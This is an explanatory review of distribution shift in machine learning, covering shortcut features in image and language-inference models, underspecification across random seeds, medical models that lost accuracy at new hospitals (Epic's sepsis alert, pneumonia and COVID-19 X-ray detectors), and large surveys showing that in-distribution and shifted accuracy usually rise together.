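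Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 22% to 81%. It also made the network more accurate on every kind of distorted image in the study except blurred ones. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, against 76.1% for a network trained on those photographs, but normal photographs were shifted data for a network trained only on repainted ones. Learning from images without useful texture did not have to cause this 16-point loss. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on the normal ones, accuracy on normal photographs was 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's, though the extra stage of training may account for some of that gain.

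### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly answers yes if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

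MNLI, the training set, contains little evidence against the word-overlap rule. It has 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second doesn't, so a model could label them correctly with another crude rule, that such pairs are contradictions.

Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions: that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, and that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it. For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They used only verbs that a model would have seen often enough in the relevant constructions in MNLI, so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure.

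All four models tested did well on MNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules work, but where the rules fail their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, did somewhat better than the others on word overlap. It got 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, its accuracy was 0%.

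BERT probably does not fail in this way because it cannot represent word order. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which takes some knowledge of sentence structure. They also found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe. BERT could apparently learn the distinction, but training on MNLI did not require it to.

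### Equal ID accuracy, different features

If several rules fit the training data, chance may decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training many copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equal ID accuracy, and they show that such models can behave very differently after a shift.

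They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger set of photographs, varying how they initialized its new weights. The first shifted test sets below are ImageNet pictures with an artificial distortion at its highest strength. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

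| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ImageNet. A copy's ImageNet score was also a poor predictor of its score on the distorted images.

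D'Amour and colleagues found the same with language. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets, but the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. In another task, models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to, and the sentence always gave enough grammatical evidence to do so. ID accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

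D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures that arise because the training data leave the choice of features open from structural failures, in which the spurious feature improves ID accuracy. In a structural failure, identically trained models should share the same defect. Colored MNIST fits this pattern, since accuracy on the test images had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across ten runs of ordinary training. Replacing one of those networks with a more robust one means giving up ID accuracy. When the training data leave the choice of features open, a developer can pick the most robust of several equally accurate models without losing accuracy on familiar data. But the developer can't identify that model from the ID test, and needs shifted data or some other knowledge of what will change.

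On a scatter plot, copies of one network form the vertical band described by Teney and colleagues, but they can lie much closer together than different networks do. BiT beats ResNet-50 by ten points on ImageNet and by 26 on ObjectNet, where copies of either network usually differ by at most a point or two. OOD accuracy can therefore still rise with ID accuracy across a wide range of models, despite chance variation between copies. That variation does, however, make rankings of similar models unreliable. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested six networks on photographs of faces. All six had ID accuracies within 1.1 points of one another, and the one with the lowest ID accuracy had the second-highest OOD accuracy.

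### Planted cues and natural ones

The size of the drop in these tests depends largely on how strong the experimenter makes the cue and how the cue changes between training and testing. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does during training, and the link between colour and label then reverses almost completely. Few natural cues are so strong or so easy to separate from the rest of the image. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of change on a task of telling men from women by their faces, with hair colour as the irrelevant cue. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8% when the test faces had hair colours that were absent from training, and from 99.1% to 28.3% when the link between hair colour and gender changed.

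Natural correlations can still cause large drops in accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using training data in which less than 1% of the examples were blond men. Accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group, a wider gap than on Waterbirds. But they chose this task because they knew of the correlation. These datasets are not a random sample of the shifts that occur in use, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

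The scores above also come from networks from 2012 to 2020, and they can't be applied to current vision-language models, which learn from far more varied data. Researchers still study shape bias in convolutional networks, and *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) looks for ways to measure and increase it.

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data, a change that happens in practice. The copies differed more on these pictures than on the standard test set, and a statistical check indicated that the smaller number of pictures from the new camera did not easily explain the difference.

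## Case reports from medicine: models that failed at a new site

When a medical model does worse at a new hospital, investigators have to work out why, since they didn't plant a misleading cue in the data themselves. The model may have relied on a spurious feature, but the new patients may also be harder to diagnose, or the new hospital may define the disease differently. The model may also never have been as good as its developer claimed.

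Medical studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. In *NeuroPlast* (2026), researchers trained a small network to detect pneumonia in X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% because the network flagged about 41% of the healthy patients, but AUC was still 0.949. A new threshold would probably recover much of the lost accuracy. The same researchers moved a skin-cancer model from Vienna to Barcelona, where the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%, so it was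 already missing more than half of melanomas before the move.

### A sepsis alert before and after its revision

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to US hospitals, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version is a logistic regression and the second a set of decision trees. Neither is a deep network, but their accuracy can drop at a new hospital for the same reasons.

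Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

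However, the validators changed how sepsis was defined and timed, as well as the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the patients would require testing both definitions on the same patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes them often already suspects an infection.

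Earlier tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Performance can also change at the same site. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

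Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly matching or exceeding the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, and the new one had a higher AUC at every site.

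| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the revised model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above the threshold who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This improvement isn't evidence of OOD generalisation, because all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so the test patients came from a familiar source. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that they can't judge how the model would perform without this step. The labels also changed. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), developers trained the second version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, and the validators used Sepsis-3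 criteria too. The first version's training labels didn't match the criteria used to test it. The improvement may therefore come partly from the labels, partly from local training and partly from the better algorithm.

The remaining differences between sites probably have more to do with the patients. The model did best where more cases began in the emergency department, and earlier research found that sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. The two systems with lower scores were also specialist centres with more complicated cases. At Michigan, the test left out 30% of the sepsis cases, because the model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count.

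A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when a disease is rare. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The thresholds in the table also show why a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's settings.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They tested each network on X-rays of new patients from those two sources and on X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

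| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network's score fell from 0.802 on its own hospital's patients to 0.717 at the NIH. But a network trained on NIH data scored only 0.750 there, so more than half of the drop seems to come from a harder test. The NIH network's score fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but this understates the problem, because it scored 0.107 lower than the network trained there. Comparing a model with one trained at the new site is therefore more informative than comparing the model's own scores at the two sites.

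Patients and labels both differed between the hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues couldn't determine how much each difference contributed.

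The pooled data provide much clearer evidence of a spurious feature. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Networks could easily learn to recognize the hospital, since one trained to do so identified more than 99.9% of the images from either source. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right were especially informative, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

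The pooled network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but the starting score was inflated because the network could recognise which hospital an image came from. Within a single hospital, where recognising the source doesn't help, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805. Its Indiana score was higher than both, and higher than the other two networks' scores there, so there is no sign that pooling the data made it worse at a new site. The Indiana figures are rough, though, because that test set contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

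These drops can't show a trade-off, because each model gives only one point on a plot of OOD against ID performance. Another experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closer to testing for one. They assembled five training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall share of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

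| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the two familiar hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana score falls at every step as the familiar score rises, as expected if the networks relied more on hospital identity as it became more informative. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the 95% intervals for the Indiana score overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 in the first row and from 0.552 to 0.730 in the last. The familiar test sets appear to have had the same imbalance as the training sets, so the five familiar scores come from five different tests.

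The problem can remain even when a model is used only where it was trained. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department images from ward images without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use signs of the department to help predict pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the image

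Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

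They then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models didn't generalise any better, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because images in scientific papers tend to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the labels might have had different meanings.

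DeGrave and colleagues looked for the spurious features by mapping which parts of an image most affected the network's answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers and the edges of the image. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280 and multiplied the odds for the negative one by about a million. At most 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the odds.

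These edits are the best evidence of a spurious feature in any of the medical cases, because they changed the suspected cue and little else. They don't measure how much of the overall drop came from the markers. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some spurious features can still help a model at a different hospital. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from elsewhere, and if either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a model can use it and still score well. Their conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease goes further than their measurements support, because they didn't work out how much of the remaining half depended on such features.

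Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on COVID-19 images from familiar sources and poor accuracy on images from new ones. More careful data collection may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It tested only particular cues, however. DeGrave and colleagues had also trained networks on the Spanish images, all from one region, and those networks did much worse on outside data too.

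### Differences between groups of patients

As with Waterbirds, a good average score can hide poor results for one group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. For each disease, they measured how much the share of missed cases differed between patient groups, such as old and young.

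Networks with higher AUC in Boston also tended to have higher AUC elsewhere, although a method called OODSelect can find subsets of chest X-rays where this relation reverses. Differences between patient groups were much less predictable. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, networks that treated the groups more equally in Boston tended to treat them less equally elsewhere. In another three, the relation was positive but weak.

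Spurious features are one plausible cause. The networks' diagnostic features also contained information about age, sex and race, and networks with more of this information generally had larger differences between groups. That doesn't prove that the networks used the information. But when Yang and colleagues chose the networks with the least of it, the differences at new sites were smaller on average than when they chose the networks that were fairest on familiar data.

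The new sites also differed in their patients, images and disease rates. One network from Stanford, trained to recognise normal X-rays, wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate on familiar data. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The comparison does not show why the rise was larger for women.

Making the networks fairer on familiar data lowered AUC only slightly. But for the same task, fairer networks had lower average precision, another measure of how well they rank patients, and the reliability of their predicted probabilities differed more between groups.

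### How common these drops are

Several recent reviews and tests suggest that models often score lower at new sites, by widely varying amounts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's models had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than the company had reported. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), every model did worse on outside data, with an average loss of 0.12 in AUC. This shared loss could come from harder cases, or from a spurious feature they had all learned. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that the share of healthy patients whom models correctly cleared fell by up to 24 points, while most models still caught more than 85% of patients with the condition.

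These studies probably exaggerate how often models fail. Researchers have more reason to investigate a widely used model when staff complain about it, and a hospital where a model works as promised has less reason to publish. Performance can also drop without a move to a new hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods, and its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other.

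## Surveys of many trained models: the two accuracies usually rise together

To find out whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together, researchers have to test many models on the same pair of datasets. They ran the first large surveys of image classifiers for a different reason. They worried that after years of competition on the same test images, models might be good only at those images.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

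CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same 10,000 test images for almost ten years, so the test was no longer independent of the models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore collected about 2,000 new images and tested 30 existing models on them (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018).

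They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords, so they looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class. The most common keyword for aeroplanes was "stealth bomber", so a random sample of aeroplanes would have been quite different. One author acted as the original student labellers had, choosing new images for each keyword, and a second removed the doubtful ones. They then matched each keyword's share to its share in CIFAR-10, deleted near-duplicates, and ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

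In a second study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the original ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class. The new test set has 10,000 images.

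| Dataset | Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
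| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, too small to explain these drops.

Fitting to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If fitting were the main cause, the latest models should have gained the least on the new images, because their designers had the most opportunity to fit the old ones. Recht and colleagues note that these results don't rule out a kind of fitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

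They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. To show how easily this can happen, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, varying only how often workers had to have selected an image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the least strict version (the one in the table above), 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on a version with only the most frequently selected images. All the images had correct labels. But this experiment doesn't fully explain the drop. Workers selected images in the least strict version slightly more often than the original images (73% against 71% of the time), so by this measure the new images should have been no harder.

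Whether better models lose less accuracy depends on how the drop is measured. In the 2018 study, one of the stronger CIFAR-10 networks fell from 96.6% to 89.5%, while an older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The stronger network lost fewer percentage points, but its error rate about tripled, from 3.4% to 10.5%, while the older network's about doubled.

### Why the ranking might hold

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which a harder test set lowers every score but preserves the order. They present it as a plausible illustration and not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The probability that the classifier gets the image right is $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, so it is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises with skill. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,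 averaging over the images gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Now apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$, to both sides. The result is a linear function of skill, and the same holds for a second test set with its own mean and variance. Eliminating $s_j$ leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

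where 1 stands for the original test set and 2 for the new one. Harder images make $v$ negative, and a wider spread of difficulty makes $u$ smaller than 1.

The model rules out a trade-off by assumption because it describes each classifier by a single number. One number can't describe the classifiers in Colored MNIST, where an image whose colour contradicts its digit is hard for a network that uses the colour and easy for one that uses the shape. The near-perfect lines on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore suggest that mostly the same images were hard for all the tested models.

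### The rescaled line and effective robustness

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is called the probit. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so on a probit axis the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. On ordinary axes, a line can't stay straight near 100%, because accuracy can't go any higher. Suppose that, for some shift, models trained in the ordinary way lie on the invented line

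$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.4$$

| ID accuracy | $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID})$ | $0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.4$ | OOD accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.40 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 95% |

The skill-and-difficulty model would produce this line if the original images had a difficulty spread of $\sigma_1 = 1$ and the new ones were 0.63 harder on average, with a spread of 1.21.

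A new training method that gives 80% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy is 6 points above the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced the name effective robustness for this difference:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_D(f))$$

where $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. (They used the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the axes in a similar way.) The purpose is to separate a method that helps specifically with shifted data from one that only makes a model better in general.

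A model can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. Suppose that, on a task with ten classes, one in eight answers from the model with 90% ID and 77% OOD accuracy were replaced by a random guess. Its accuracy would fall to 80% ID and 69% OOD. The line predicts 64% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of 5 points, although it is worse on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy compared with the same model without the new method. In this example, it is −8 points.

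### Surveys of ImageNet models

Several shifted test sets use all or some of ImageNet's classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the five that later studies use most.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | The new test set that Recht and colleagues collected |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of objects from 200 classes |
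| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of objects from the ImageNet classes |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified |

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that developers had trained or modified to make them robust. For models trained in the standard way, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Most of the 86 robust models followed the same linear trends. Many handled artificial distortions such as noise and blur better, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

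Some methods produced effective robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on the shifted data. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny input changes chosen to cause errors. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But where Taori and colleagues could compare them with an ordinary ResNet-50, they were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames. The effect of a method can differ between shifts. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training.

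Training on more varied data gave the most consistent gains, but they were small on ImageNet-V2. In the best case, a network trained with an extra 300 million images had an accuracy gap of 7.5 points between the two test sets, where the line predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Training on fewer ImageNet images or classes lowered accuracy without moving models off the line, so the number of images did not seem to explain the gains.

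The way researchers choose test images can also make the relationship between the two accuracies nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate on ImageNet than that network did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

### More than 3,000 models

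Miller and colleagues extended the surveys to other tasks and to older classifiers, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They trained more than 3,000 models, including modern networks. Some of their data came from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, after the probit rescaling.

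| Training data | Later data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the new test set from Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, photographs from wildlife cameras | Cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
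| iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The researchers also varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10. They changed model size and regularisation strength, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on between 1% and 80% of the images. All of these changes moved models along the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The two accuracies therefore rise and fall together when a single setting changes, as well as across different models. On these shifts, a developer who stops training early or uses a smaller network loses accuracy on both datasets, and the best model on familiar data is a good choice for shifted data too.

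Small trade-offs among the best models are still possible. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the one to CIFAR-10.1, ordinary training always produces models within one percentage point of the line relating the two accuracies. That margin can matter when the leading models are only a few tenths of a point apart. Teney and colleagues argue that the choice of models to survey can hide cases where one accuracy falls as the other rises.

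*CNS-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark that changes images by gradually increasing amounts, also found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. Larger networks did better after the shift, which the paper attributes to their higher ID accuracy. Among networks of one family, the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, with ID accuracy held fixed, was −0.36. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between ID and OOD accuracy as well known and removes its effect before testing whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another.

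### Shifts without a line

One exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, the breast-tissue slides on which models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% after the shift. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed doesn't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

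Part of the spread may come from the test set. Pieces of tissue from the same slide look alike, so thousands of them may contain much less information than thousands of independent images. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a small number of images, and OOD accuracy became much more variable.

They found another exception when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. With noise of equal strength in every direction, the $R^2$ was only 0.44. With noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images themselves, it was 0.93. They had expected this difference from a theoretical model with two classes, each a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the noise level $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also moves the class centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random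 direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so the movement hardly affects the classifier. If $\beta = \gamma\sigma$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.009 for 100,000 dimensions, which means an almost perfect line, but 1.9 for two dimensions, which is too large to guarantee a line.

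The theorem also shows which shifts could disrupt the linear relationship between the two accuracies. In the earlier example with two features, the shift changes the feature that classifiers rely on to different degrees, so its direction isn't random with respect to them. The same is true of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, where the experimenters reversed a cue that they expected networks to use. The surveys don't contradict these laboratory tests, because a new camera or a new batch of Flickr photographs changes many things slightly instead of completely changing one important cue.

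### What lifted CLIP above the line

The models on a line all learned from the same training distribution. Pretraining on other data sometimes changes the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, the networks were more accurate but stayed on the original line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images. They formed a different line for wildlife photographs. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints might help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

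The largest departure from this trend came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image network and text network are trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph without training on labelled ImageNet examples, a user writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the text whose output is closest to that of the image.

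Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP loses only about 6 when used zero-shot, an advantage that shrinks with further training on ImageNet. The difference is much larger for sketches. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68% on ImageNet, but one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 42% on the sketches with only 63% on ImageNet.

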